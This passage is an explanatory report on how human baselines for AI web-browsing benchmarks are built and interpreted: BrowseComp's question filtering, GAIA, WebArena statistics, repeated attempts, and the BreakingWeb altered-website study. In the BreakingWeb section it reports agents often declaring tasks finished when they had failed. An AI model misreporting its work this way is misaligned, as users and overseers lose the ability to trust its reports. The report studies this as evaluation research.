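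Errors like these lower agents' scores more than the human score. An agent that finds the right answer loses a point if the stored answer is wrong. During validation, two careful annotators would both have disagreed with a wrong stored answer, and the question would not have counted towards the human score. Agents are also scored on any repaired questions, which the human score appears to leave out. If the benchmark consists of all the valid drafts plus the repaired questions, about 42 questions, or 9% of the total, were repaired.

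### How trainers wrote BrowseComp's questions

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 with 1,266 questions. The company's human trainers, who write material for training and testing models, started from a fact and worked backwards to a question, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*.

*BrowseComp*, Lee's (2025) summary of the benchmark, reproduces a sample question that the trainers received. The answer is the title of a paper presented between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Confirming a title only requires looking up two people, but finding it means searching through several years of conference papers, because search engines offer no way to filter papers by where the fourth author went to college.

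This makes the questions hard to answer and easy to mark. The trainers also made sure that they were hard. Lee lists three checks:

- OpenAI's models at the time, including GPT-4o with browsing and an early version of its Deep Research agent, failed to answer the question.
- The answer didn't appear in the first few pages of Google results.
- A second person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes.

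Trainers revised or rejected questions that turned out to be too easy.

A question written backwards from its answer can have more than one correct answer. The writer knows the intended answer fits every clue but can't easily tell whether another answer does too. OpenAI removed 21 of BrowseComp's original 1,287 questions because the reference answer was ambiguous or wrong. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for documents that supported the stored answers, and 830 of 1,005 questions passed. Many of the others may simply have lacked accessible evidence.

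### BrowseComp's human study

OpenAI also had trainers attempt 1,255 questions that they had not written, with a limit of about two hours per question. Lee gives the counts behind the published percentages. The trainers "solved" 367 questions (29.2%), and 317 of their answers to those questions (86.4%) matched the reference answers.

"Solved" here means that the trainer arrived at an answer, whether or not it was correct. Of the 1,255 attempts, 317 (about 25%) ended in a matching answer.

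| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that matched the reference | 317 | 25.3% |
| Answer that did not match | 50 | 4.0% |
| Gave up | 888 | 70.8% |

The 25% is the figure to compare with an agent's score, because an agent gets no credit for an answer that doesn't match. The 29.2% is easier to find. The online summary *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, for example, reports that people solved 29.2% of the problems and abandoned the other 70.8%, which counts the 50 mismatched answers as solved. Some of those 50 may have been correct answers that also fit every clue, so the share of questions people answered correctly is probably between 25% and 29%.

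A later study found a similar result with different people. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces a benchmark of questions that depend on facts published within the previous 90 days, so that models can't answer them from memory. To check that it was about as hard as BrowseComp, its developers asked annotators who had written none of the new questions to attempt both sets using only web search. The annotators had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

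This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was specific to its own trainers. But the match between the two benchmarks is less surprising because the developers trained their question writers on BrowseComp and discarded any new question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes.

### What giving up does to the score

About 95% of the trainers' failures (888 of 938) were abandoned searches rather than wrong answers. BrowseComp's human score therefore depends heavily on how long people were willing or allowed to search. A trainer who stopped after two hours might have found the answer in the third hour, or might never have found it.

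Human studies on similar benchmarks show the same pattern. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which covers Korean topics, gave people only 30 minutes per question. They ran out of time on 44 questions and answered 7 incorrectly. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had six people attempt 100 questions each, with two hours per question and no AI assistance. They solved 22% and gave up on the other 78%.

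These studies also report their results differently. BrowseComp and K-BrowseComp count wrong answers separately, while EvoBrowseComp reports only whether people solved a question within two hours or gave up after two hours. So it is unclear whether EvoBrowseComp's 22% corresponds to the 29% of BrowseComp questions that people answered or the 25% for which their answer matched the reference answer.

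Agents can have an advantage over people when a search runs too long. In LiveBrowseComp's experiments, when an agent reached its limit of 250 steps or the limit on how much text it could handle, the researchers told it to answer with whatever it had found so far. People who gave up on a BrowseComp question left no answer, even if they had a promising candidate. If they had all guessed and 10% of the guesses had been correct, people's score would have risen from 25% to about 32%.

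The trainers chose which questions to abandon and presumably finished the easier ones, so their score of 86% on the questions they finished is not a fairer measure of how they did overall. It does show that when a trainer offered an answer, it was usually right. Answers from OpenAI's agents were much less dependable. Weights & Biases reports that models with browsing were often highly confident in wrong answers.

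Long searches also make human studies time-consuming. If each of the 888 abandoned attempts lasted two hours, the trainers spent almost 1,800 hours on questions they never answered, compared with about five hours for WebArena's whole human study. In EvoBrowseComp, the abandoned questions alone took about 156 hours per person, or roughly four working weeks. Asking the same people to attempt every question a second time would double the time required, which may help explain why benchmark developers rarely do it.

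### How BrowseComp-ZH checked its questions

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese successor to BrowseComp, gives more detail on how developers select such questions. The researchers recruited ten experts, all with a master's degree or doctorate, who started from a known answer and wrote a question to fit it. In one question, the answer is a television drama, and the clues are the year the second female lead started acting, the home town of the first female lead's husband, and when the male lead appeared on a famous New Year's show.

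The writers tried three sets of keywords on each of three search engines, Baidu, Bing and Google. If the answer appeared on the first page of results, they revised the question. They also made a question harder if both GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek found the answer easily with web search. This left 480 drafts, which then went through two more rounds:

| Round | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
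| Another annotator searches for ten minutes without AI | 76 questions that the annotator solved | 404 |
| Annotators check whether AI agents' answers also fit the clues | 115 questions with more than one valid answer | 289 |

The first round worked in the opposite way to GAIA's validation. The annotators solved 16% of the draft questions within ten minutes, and the developers removed those questions. The same annotators therefore had a ten-minute success rate of zero on the questions that remained. New annotators would probably solve some of them in that time, because some of the first group's failures were bad luck.

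In the second round, the developers had several AI agents, including OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer each question. Annotators then checked whether any answer that differed from the intended one also met all the conditions. They found such an answer for 28% of the questions, even though experts had meant each question to have only one. The check can only find alternatives that an agent proposes, so a few may remain.

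OpenAI removed only 1.6% of BrowseComp's questions for ambiguous or wrong answers. Its trainers may have written more specific clues, or the company may have found fewer of the other valid answers. If it missed some, both people and agents have lost points for correct answers.

### Selecting questions that models fail

Filtering questions by model performance shifts the comparison between people and models in the opposite direction from filtering by human failure. BrowseComp's trainers checked that GPT-4o and o1 couldn't answer the questions, which partly explains why both models scored below 10% on the finished benchmark.

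K-BrowseComp's developers built a separate set of 100 synthetic questions, using GPT-5.4-mini's failures to help choose them. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered only 26% correctly. The paper reports higher accuracy for people, which fits a test built around models' weaknesses. The developers sensibly treat the set as a stress test and exclude it from the main score.

Wang and colleagues used six models to filter EvoBrowseComp in two ways. They dropped questions that all six models answered correctly. They also had each model attempt every question three times, and dropped the question if more than 80% of the 18 answers agreed on the same wrong answer, assuming that this answer was also valid. This is a reasonable way to find ambiguous questions automatically, but it could also remove clear questions that mislead every model in the same way. People might not make the same mistake, so removing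 such questions could hide an advantage that they have over agents.

BrowseComp's developers kept only questions that GPT-4o and o1 failed and that a person couldn't solve in ten minutes. It is unclear which filter had the larger effect on the comparison between people and agents. The balance has probably shifted against people over time, because newer models weren't used to choose the questions and may not share the weaknesses of GPT-4o and o1. People haven't changed in the same way, so the ten-minute filter still puts them at a disadvantage.

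### Comparing the two human scores

GAIA and BrowseComp both have hundreds of short factual questions, but their human scores come from very different procedures.

| | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for dropping or revising a question | Annotators disagreed about the answer | A person, a model or a search engine found the answer quickly |
| People behind the human score | The annotators who validated the questions | Trainers who had not written the question |
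| Time per question | 7 to 18 minutes on average, depending on the level | Up to about two hours |
| Human score | 92% | 25% |

Both kinds of selection are reasonable. GAIA's developers had to remove questions with two correct answers because they are useless for automatic marking. BrowseComp's developers wanted to compare strong agents, and questions that every agent answers correctly don't help with that. The selection becomes a problem when someone treats the resulting human score as a measure of how well people search the web.

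GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% on GAIA in 2023, far below the human score of 92%. In 2025, Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, about twice the human score. Agents had certainly improved, but these figures alone don't show that they overtook people at web research within a year and a half, because the human score also fell by 67 points between the two benchmarks. That drop reflects differences between the tests rather than a change in people's ability to search. Lee also notes that OpenAI had trained Deep Research specifically for tasks like BrowseComp's, while nothing suggests that the human trainers who attempted BrowseComp had practised for it.

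Neither 92% nor 25% is an estimate of how often people find what they are looking for online. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of the questions people try to answer on the web, including the easy ones BrowseComp's trainers rejected and the ambiguous ones GAIA's annotators couldn't agree on.

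## What can be calculated from one attempt per task?

With one attempt per task, researchers can estimate people's average success rate and how precise that estimate is. They need at least two attempts per task to estimate how consistently people succeed.

### The average and its standard error

Assume for now that each attempt is made by a person picked at random, and let pᵢ be the probability that an attempt at task i succeeds. This probability averages over differences between people and over each person's good and bad days. An attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its expected score is pᵢ. The average score over all tasks is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average pᵢ for the kinds of people and tasks that the researchers sampled, however much the tasks vary in difficulty.

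The standard error indicates how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for tasks marked right or wrong as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. In WebArena, students completed 133 of 170 tasks, or 78.2%, so the standard error of their success rate is √(0.782 × 0.218 / 170), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that rate, from about 72% to 84%.

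Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so this interval describes success on tasks like WebArena's in general. If new people attempted the same 170 tasks, the choice of tasks would add no uncertainty, and the standard error could be anywhere between 0 and 3.2 points. It would be 0 if each task always had the same outcome, because the new people would also complete 133 tasks. With only one attempt per task, we can't tell where in this range it falls.

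Researchers can measure how much an agent's score varies between runs by running the whole benchmark again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, ten times for each of six agent setups. A setup's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Many papers claim smaller improvements than that based on one run.

### Five students are not 170 independent people

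The standard formula treats the 170 results as independent, but they came from only five students. Assuming the students split the tasks equally, one unusually careless student would have affected about a fifth of the results.

If students' personal success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of the average would be 0.10²/5 + 0.160/170. The first term comes from the luck of which five students took part, and the second covers everything else. The standard error would rise from 3.2 to 5.4 points, and the interval would widen to about 68% to 89%. Doubling the number of tasks would only reduce the standard error to about 5.0 points, because the first term would stay the same.

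The 10 points are only an illustration. A researcher who had to estimate the spread from the five students' own averages would usually replace the 1.96 multiplier with 2.78, because five people give a poor idea of how much people differ. This would widen the interval to about 63% to 93%. Even the wider interval would apply only to people like these computer science graduate students.

Miller discusses the same problem for questions that come in groups. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are larger when results within a group are positively correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44.

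The 812 tasks WebArena gives agents are also grouped, since they come from 241 templates. For an agent that scores 80%, the ordinary standard error is 1.4 points. If tasks from the same template always succeeded or failed together, it would be about 2.6 points. The human study avoided this problem by using one task per template, but its results are still grouped by student.

### Comparing an agent with people

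The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. Oyamada and colleagues compared their agent's 80.4% with the students' 78.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 4.3. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points in the students' favor to 11 points in the agent's. It does not account for there being only five students.

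Miller recommends comparing results task by task where possible. Tasks that are hard for one participant tend to be hard for another, and taking the difference on each task removes some of this shared variation. If the correlation between the agent's results and the students' results were 0.3, the standard error of the difference would fall from 4.3 to about 3.6 points, which is still too large to establish a lead of 2.2 points. This method works with one attempt per task, as long as researchers publish the result for each task.

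### What the average hides

Results vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and attempts at the same task can turn out differently. If m is the average of the pᵢ, the total variance of single results splits as follows:

m(1 − m) = variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within tasks

With one attempt per task, we can calculate only the sum of the two parts of the variance. Because each result is 0 or 1, that sum follows from the average and adds no information. If the average is 0.78, the total variance is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172, regardless of how much comes from each part.

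The division strongly affects the results of repeated attempts. The table compares three imaginary sets of tasks on which people succeed 78% of the time. Consistency is the average of (2pᵢ − 1)², the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

| | 78% chance on every task | Certain success on 56% of tasks, 50% chance on the rest | Certain success on 78% of tasks, certain failure on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
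| Average success | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.062 | 0.172 |
| Variance within tasks | 0.172 | 0.110 | 0 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| pass@5 (at least one succeeds) | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1 |

If every task has a 78% chance of success on each attempt, retrying after a failure is worthwhile, because five attempts almost always include a success. If the outcomes are fixed, retrying is a waste of time. A study with one attempt per task would produce the same kind of data in either case, a list of results of which about 78% are successes, so no statistical analysis of that list can distinguish between them.

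Adding more tasks doesn't help either. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) studied data with many items and a few trials each, such as five years of flu records for a million people. They showed that t trials per item give information only about the averages of pᵢ, pᵢ², and so on up to pᵢᵗ. The average of pᵢᵏ is pass^k, so one attempt per task gives only pass^1, the ordinary success rate. Researchers need five attempts per task to estimate pass^5 without further assumptions.

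In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) trace this problem to Frederic Lord's work in psychology in the 1960s, on tests that many people took but that had few questions. They found a method that recovers the spread of probabilities about as accurately as is possible, but when there are few trials per item, its accuracy still depends on that number, t. However many items there are, any method's average error will exceed 1/(4t) in some cases, which is 25 percentage points with one trial.

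The average does set some limits. If people succeed 78% of the time, pass^5 must lie between 0.29 and 0.78, and consistency must be at least 0.31. The limits are tighter when the average is close to 0 or 1. Taken at face value, GAIA's human score of 92% implies a consistency of at least 0.71, while BrowseComp's 25% implies at least 0.25.

### Why the consistency formula fails with one attempt

Because pᵢ is unknown, researchers replace it with the observed success rate on each task. With one attempt, that rate can only be 1 or 0. The formula gives (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 for a success and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 for a failure. The average is therefore 1 whatever the true values of pᵢ, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would appear perfectly consistent.

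Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by running each agent five times per task, but the formula still overstates consistency when there are few attempts. If the true consistency is C and there are K attempts per task, the formula gives C + (1 − C)/K on average. The coin-tossing agent, whose true consistency is 0, would score about 0.2 with five attempts per task.

This could distort a comparison between people and agents, because researchers can afford fewer attempts by people than by agents. Suppose both have a 78% chance of success on every task, so that their true consistency is 0.31. People given two attempts per task would score about 0.66, while an agent given five would score about 0.45 and look much less consistent.

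Replacing the formula's value V with (KV − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts per task, removes the bias. For example, a value of 0.60 from five attempts becomes 0.50. With one attempt, the correction divides by zero and gives no estimate, which is better than reporting the uncorrected value of 1.

### Why two attempts are enough

With two independent attempts per task, the corrected estimate is simpler to calculate. Two attempts match if both succeed, which has probability pᵢ², or both fail, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)². Doubling the sum of these probabilities and subtracting 1 gives (2pᵢ − 1)². So if a is the share of tasks on which the two attempts match, the estimate of consistency is 2a − 1.

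Suppose people attempted each of the 170 WebArena tasks twice and the outcomes matched on 140. Then a is 0.82 and the estimated consistency is 0.65, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.76 if the tasks are independent. That interval would rule out both a 78% chance of success on every task and a fixed outcome on every task.

Two attempts per task are enough because the estimate only has to be right for the whole set. They reveal very little about any single task, since a task with two successes might have a success probability of 100% or 60%. Tian and colleagues give the example of flipping many coins twice each. If about a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land one of each, almost all of the coins must be close to fair, because there would be more matching pairs if many were biased.

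A second attempt also narrows the possible range for pass^5. If the average success rate is 0.78 and consistency is 0.56, pass^5 must be between about 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.29 to 0.78 when only the average is known.

GAIA already has two attempts per question, by different people, but its published figures can't be used in this way. None of the valid questions had two wrong answers, so the only matches are two right answers, on about 84% of the questions. That would give a consistency of 0.68, which is impossible because a 92% success rate implies at least 0.71.

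Some researchers use a different measure, the *intraclass correlation*. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. For the three sets of tasks in the table, it would be 0, 0.36 and 1. It also requires repeated attempts, and it depends on how varied the tasks are, so a low value doesn't always mean that an agent is erratic. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would have an intraclass correlation of 0, even though its consistency would be 0.96.

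"Intraclass correlation" can also refer to a different comparison. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to separate real differences between agent configurations from differences between runs of the same configuration. It reports the result for each task separately, because pooling would make differences in average score between tasks look like differences between configurations.

### Differences between people and differences within a person

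Two attempts at a task may have different outcomes because two people differ or because one person's performance varies. Suppose half of all people know what a merge request is and always complete a certain WebArena task, while the other half don't know and always fail. Two people picked at random would get different results half the time, so the 2a − 1 formula would give a consistency of 0, even though each person is perfectly consistent. Showing that people are more consistent than agents therefore requires repeated attempts by the same person.

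*Generalizability theory*, a branch of educational and psychological testing, deals with this kind of problem. It began with Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), who reinterpreted a test's reliability as how well one can generalise from a single observation to all the observations that would have served equally well. For example, a school that tests a pupil on Tuesday with one set of questions wants to know how the pupil would do on other days and with other questions.

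Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe how this works. Researchers divide each score into an overall average and several separate contributions, then estimate how much variance each contribution adds. For people attempting web tasks, there are four main sources of variation:

- *Person:* some people are better at web tasks in general.
- *Task:* some tasks are harder for everyone.
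- *Person-task match:* a programmer may do well on software tasks but struggle in the back office of an online store.
- *Occasion:* the same person may misread an instruction one day and understand it the next.

The sources that researchers can separate depend on who attempts what.

| Design | What researchers can separate |
|---|---|
| One person attempts each task, as in WebArena | Person, if the results identify each participant. Task, match and occasion remain mixed. |
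| Everyone attempts every task once | Person and task. Match and occasion remain mixed. |
| Everyone attempts every task at least twice | All four |

The middle row still mixes match and occasion because each person has only one result per task. If a programmer fails a store task, that doesn't show whether they would always fail it or just had a bad moment.

### What repeated tests of schoolchildren found

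In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) analysed tests in which people did practical tasks rather than answering multiple-choice questions. In five datasets, covering school science and mathematics and jobs in the US Navy and Marine Corps, how well each task suited each person appeared to account for 48% to 82% of the variance in scores. But people did each task only once, so those figures also include variation between occasions.

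One smaller group, 26 pupils in the fifth and sixth grades, did two science experiments in May and again in October. They tested which paper towel absorbed the most water and which conditions small crustaceans called sow bugs preferred. Two raters scored the pupils' notebooks.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between pupils | 4% |
| Person-task match | 32% |
| Change in a pupil's performance on a particular task between occasions | 59% |
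| Everything else | about 5% |

Most of the variance came from pupils doing better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. If the pupils had been tested only once, researchers would have attributed this variance to certain pupils being suited to certain experiments.

With 26 pupils and two tasks, the exact percentages are not very precise. The pupils also scored fairly high on average, which left less room for lasting differences between them to show, and five months is long enough for children to learn or forget things. But the pattern has also appeared in other studies. Brennan reports in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) that the few studies with repeated occasions usually found this task-specific change to be much larger than the stable person-task match, and found little sign that people had generally good or bad days. Brennan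 warns against drawing general conclusions from so few studies, and says researchers rarely repeat such tests because it is expensive and ordinary testing doesn't require it.

*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up to the 1993 research, reanalysed the data after Cronbach and others pointed out that earlier studies had confused two sources of error. One is how well a pupil matches a particular task, and the other is how differently the same pupil does the same task on another day. The reanalysis found that both mattered. Sorting tasks into similar groups before choosing a sample can reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

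AI researchers have started to use the same theory, with models in place of people. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed the scores of five models on four safety benchmarks, with four kinds of *scaffold* (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance, so how safe a model appeared depended heavily on the benchmark. The study also estimated how well the scores would generalise to other benchmarks and scaffolds, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

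The reasons the WebArena students failed hint at which sources matter for web tasks. Half of the failures came from misread requests and unfinished answers, which might not happen on another occasion. The more serious failures may reflect a lasting gap in the student's knowledge, in which case the same student would probably fail again. A single attempt doesn't show whether either guess is right.

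## What happens when people attempt the same web task again?

People who fail a web task often succeed when they try again. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a computer told people when an answer was wrong, and the share who had found the right answer rose from 57% after one attempt to 89% after five. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), people repeated every task once, including those they had completed, and the success rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

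### Retrying after a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 46 people, mostly university students, and paid them $10 an hour to answer 58 factual questions by searching the web. They chose questions that WebGPT, an early web-searching system from OpenAI, had answered incorrectly, and removed the ambiguous ones. About 42 people attempted each question, compared with one or two people for most of the benchmarks in earlier sections.

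Before searching, participants rated how familiar and how difficult the question looked. They then browsed freely, marked at least one passage as evidence, and submitted an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answer with a list of accepted ones. If the answer was wrong, participants learned this at once and could watch a replay of their browsing. They had to choose a reason for the error and a plan for the next attempt before trying again. After five failures they could give up.

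The first correct answer ended the task, so the experiment measures how well people recover from failure but not how consistently they succeed. A person who succeeded on the first attempt might have failed on another day.

Zhang and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, the same questions, the same feedback and up to five attempts. They tried each model in four setups. GPT-4o-mini did better in all of them:

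| | Correct at first attempt | Correct within five | Recovered after a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.6% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, choosing its searches and pages | 58.6% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering from search results | 50.0% | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, controlling a browser | 36.8% | 59.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without the web | 34.5% | 55.2% | 31.6% |

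The best agent matched people on the first attempt but recovered less often than they did. The agent that controlled a browser did worse than the simpler search agents because it tended to guess web addresses from memory instead of searching.

The size of the gap in recovery is uncertain. The best agent failed 24 of the 58 questions and recovered on 12 of them, so its 50% recovery rate has a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 69%. The two recovery rates also cover different failures. People's failures presumably include many slips on questions that most other participants got right, and those are easier to correct than failures on questions that are hard for everyone.

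### Why later attempts succeeded less often

If every attempt had a 56.6% chance of success, 98.5% of people (1 − 0.434⁵) would have answered correctly within five attempts. The actual figure was 88.9%, so 11.1% were still wrong, about seven times the expected 1.5%.

The 46 participants took on 2,424 questions and made 5,370 attempts. About 1,372 of the first attempts succeeded. The remaining 2,946 attempts produced about 784 successes, a rate of 27%. People who found a question easy answered it and stopped, so the later attempts came from people who were struggling with a question. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people got worse at searching.

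Zhang and colleagues concluded from the number of attempts people needed to succeed that the chance of success was roughly constant from one attempt to the next. That can't be true of all attempts, given the fall from 57% to 27%. Their count also leaves out the 268 cases in which people gave up, which were the hardest.

Quitting probably had little effect on the five-attempt figure, because people had to fail five times before they could stop. But the rule may have encouraged participants who wanted to abandon a question after two attempts to submit three quick wrong answers. The share who ever succeeded was also 88.9%, so almost nobody succeeded after the fifth attempt.

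The rise from 57% to 89% may well reflect people learning from their mistakes, but the published totals also fit a model in which nobody learns. In this model, the person is certain to answer correctly in 39% of cases and has a 29% chance on every attempt in the other 61%. It predicts 56.6% success on the first attempt, 88.9% within five, and an average of 2.12 attempts, compared with the 2.14 that Zhang and colleagues report. A control group that retried without feedback or reflection would show how much the feedback contributed.

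Feedback can also help people even when they learn little from it. A person who is torn between two plausible names and submits the wrong one can then submit the other. Someone searching at home isn't told that an answer is wrong and may go on believing it. The first-attempt figure of 56.6% is therefore the better guide to how often people searching alone would end up with the right answer to such questions, although some would check further if they had doubts.

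### What people changed between attempts

Zhang and colleagues compared the search queries in each attempt with those in the previous one, using two measures of similarity. The first is word overlap, the number of words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. For example, "smoke gets in your eyes original singer" and "smoke gets in your eyes 1933 Broadway cast" share five of ten words, so their overlap is 0.5. The second uses a language model to convert each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers.

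People's queries moved further from the meaning of the original question with each attempt. GPT-4o-mini reworded its queries but stayed close to the question's meaning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people changed their strategy after an error, while the model mostly rephrased. This is a plausible explanation of the difference in recovery, but they don't show that the people who changed their queries most were the ones who recovered. People's queries may also drift from the question because they are lost.

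The participants' written reflections support the same conclusion. When participants blamed an ineffective search, they planned to improve the search in 32% of cases and to read sources more thoroughly in 34%. When they blamed the format of their answer, they planned to correct the format in 57% of cases. Some participants therefore recovered by correcting the form of their answer, which requires a different skill from finding information.

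One of the questions was "Who sang Smoke Gets in Your Eyes first?" The accepted answer is Tamara Drasin, who sang it on Broadway in 1933. Zhang and colleagues describe a participant who first answered "G. Niesen", meaning Gertrude Niesen, who recorded the song. After learning that this was wrong, the participant decided they had misread the question, looked further and found Drasin on the second attempt.

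The four GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B setups had more trouble. The model without web access named a series of singers and failed all five attempts. The version that answered from search results switched between Niesen and "Tamara" and never gave the surname. The agent that chose its own searches succeeded on its fourth attempt. The agent that controlled a browser repeated Niesen three times and succeeded on its fifth.

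The participant recovered partly by working out what the questioner meant. "Sang first" could reasonably refer to the first recording, but the message that Niesen was wrong ruled out that reading. Without that message, a careful searcher could have stopped at Niesen with good evidence.

### Newer agents and recovery from error

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B are small models, far behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the same questions. Two studies from October 2026 offer indirect evidence.

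*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents doing web and office tasks. The web tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, and the agent attempting them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help, and in 553 of those cases the record shows the agent noticing that something had gone wrong. The 52% is close to the 50% recovery rate of GPT-4o-mini's best agent, but the two figures measure different things. The GPT-4o-mini agent had already submitted a wrong answer and been told it was wrong, whereas the agents in this study had to notice a single misstep on their own during an attempt.

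*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compares people and language models on games whose rules the player has to discover. People failed to reach a goal or an intermediate goal 1,002 times and later recovered in 916 cases (91%). The models recovered in 728 of 822 cases (89%), but their figure is inflated because it covers only games they went on to win, and a player who never recovers doesn't win. Still, it's risky to assume after this result that today's agents merely rephrase after a failure. The people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may no longer have an advantage in recovery, and running current models on the 58 questions would test this inexpensively.

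### The same task on a normal and an altered website

Yin and colleagues built the BreakingWeb benchmark to test whether agents cope when a website does not work as expected. It has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, including a shop, an email service and a patient portal. An agent does each task once on the normal website and once on an altered version, with the same instruction and requirements for success.

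The alterations imitate faults and nuisances people meet online. The shop might contain several near-copies of the right product, a page might respond slowly, or a click might have no effect. In one common alteration, the website shows a message that a change was saved when it wasn't. Yin and colleagues required every alteration to leave some visible sign and a way to complete the task.

The checker looks at the website's database after each attempt. When the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an attempt passes only if all five change and no other email does.

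Six agents that read web pages as text, running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, completed an average of 56% of tasks on the normal websites and 33% on the altered ones. The drop averaged 22.9 points and ranged from 17.9 to 27.6. People's success rate on the first attempt fell 10.0 points, from 76.4% to 66.4%.

Most of the agents' failures ended with the agent reporting that it had finished. When an agent reported this on an altered website, it had failed between 54% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. In one task, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received a false success message, and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal website.

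People were less likely than agents to think they had finished a task when they hadn't. They failed 47 of 140 first attempts on altered websites, so even if they thought they had finished every time, they were wrong at most 34% of the time. On tasks where the main difficulty was checking that a change had taken effect, people succeeded 85% of the time on the first attempt, while the best agents succeeded about 41% of the time. The human figure is based on only about 20 tasks.

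Yin and colleagues describe the agents' drop as three to five times larger than people's, based on people's 5.7-point drop on their second attempts. People's first attempts are the fairer comparison because agents began every task with no memory of it, and by that measure the agents' drop was 1.8 to 2.8 times larger. The strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 44.5% of tasks on the altered websites. People were 30.5 points ahead of it on their second attempts and 21.9 points ahead on their first.

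The 10-point drop for people is imprecise. With 140 tasks in each condition, a simple 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20 points, though an analysis that matched the tasks would probably narrow it. The agents' figures also cover all 519 tasks, while people attempted a selection with equal numbers from each website and difficulty level.

### Repeating a task immediately

Four research collaborators produced the human scores. Each did 35 tasks on normal websites and 35 on altered ones. Nobody did both versions of the same task or worked on a website they had designed. Each person made a first, *cold* attempt at a task, then made a second, *warm* attempt immediately after the website was reset.

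| | Success | Median time | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal website, cold | 76.4% | 75.7 seconds | 37 |
| Normal website, warm | 80.7% | 32.3 seconds | 26.5 |
| Altered website, cold | 66.4% | 82.0 seconds | 47 |
| Altered website, warm | 75.0% | 39.7 seconds | 32 |

When people repeated a task, the time they took fell by more than half, while the number of browser events (actions such as clicks, key presses and scrolling) fell by about 30%. They apparently saved most of that time by reading and deciding what to do faster.

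Success rose by 12 tasks on the altered websites and by 6 on the normal ones. This makes sense because a person who has found out that the "Saved" message is false knows to check for it next time. "Cold" is relative here, because the collaborators may have used the real shop or email service for years, and only the particular task was new to them.

A warm attempt is a poor measure of consistency because it can be biased in either direction. Practice turns some failures into successes, which makes a person look less consistent than they would on two equally fresh attempts. But a person who misread the instruction a minute ago will often repeat the misreading from memory, which makes them look more consistent than they would after a week.

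Whether a second attempt would help also depends on why the first one failed. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark that relies more on images than WebArena does, seven college students completed 88.7% of 230 tasks. One student put an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list, a mistake that a second attempt might well have fixed. Others searched for a particular post for five to ten minutes and gave up because they assumed the task was impossible. If they had started again at once, with no hint that the post existed, they would probably have given up again.

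It is unclear whether BreakingWeb's participants learned if their cold attempt had succeeded before they began the warm one. If they did, some of the gain came from feedback, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

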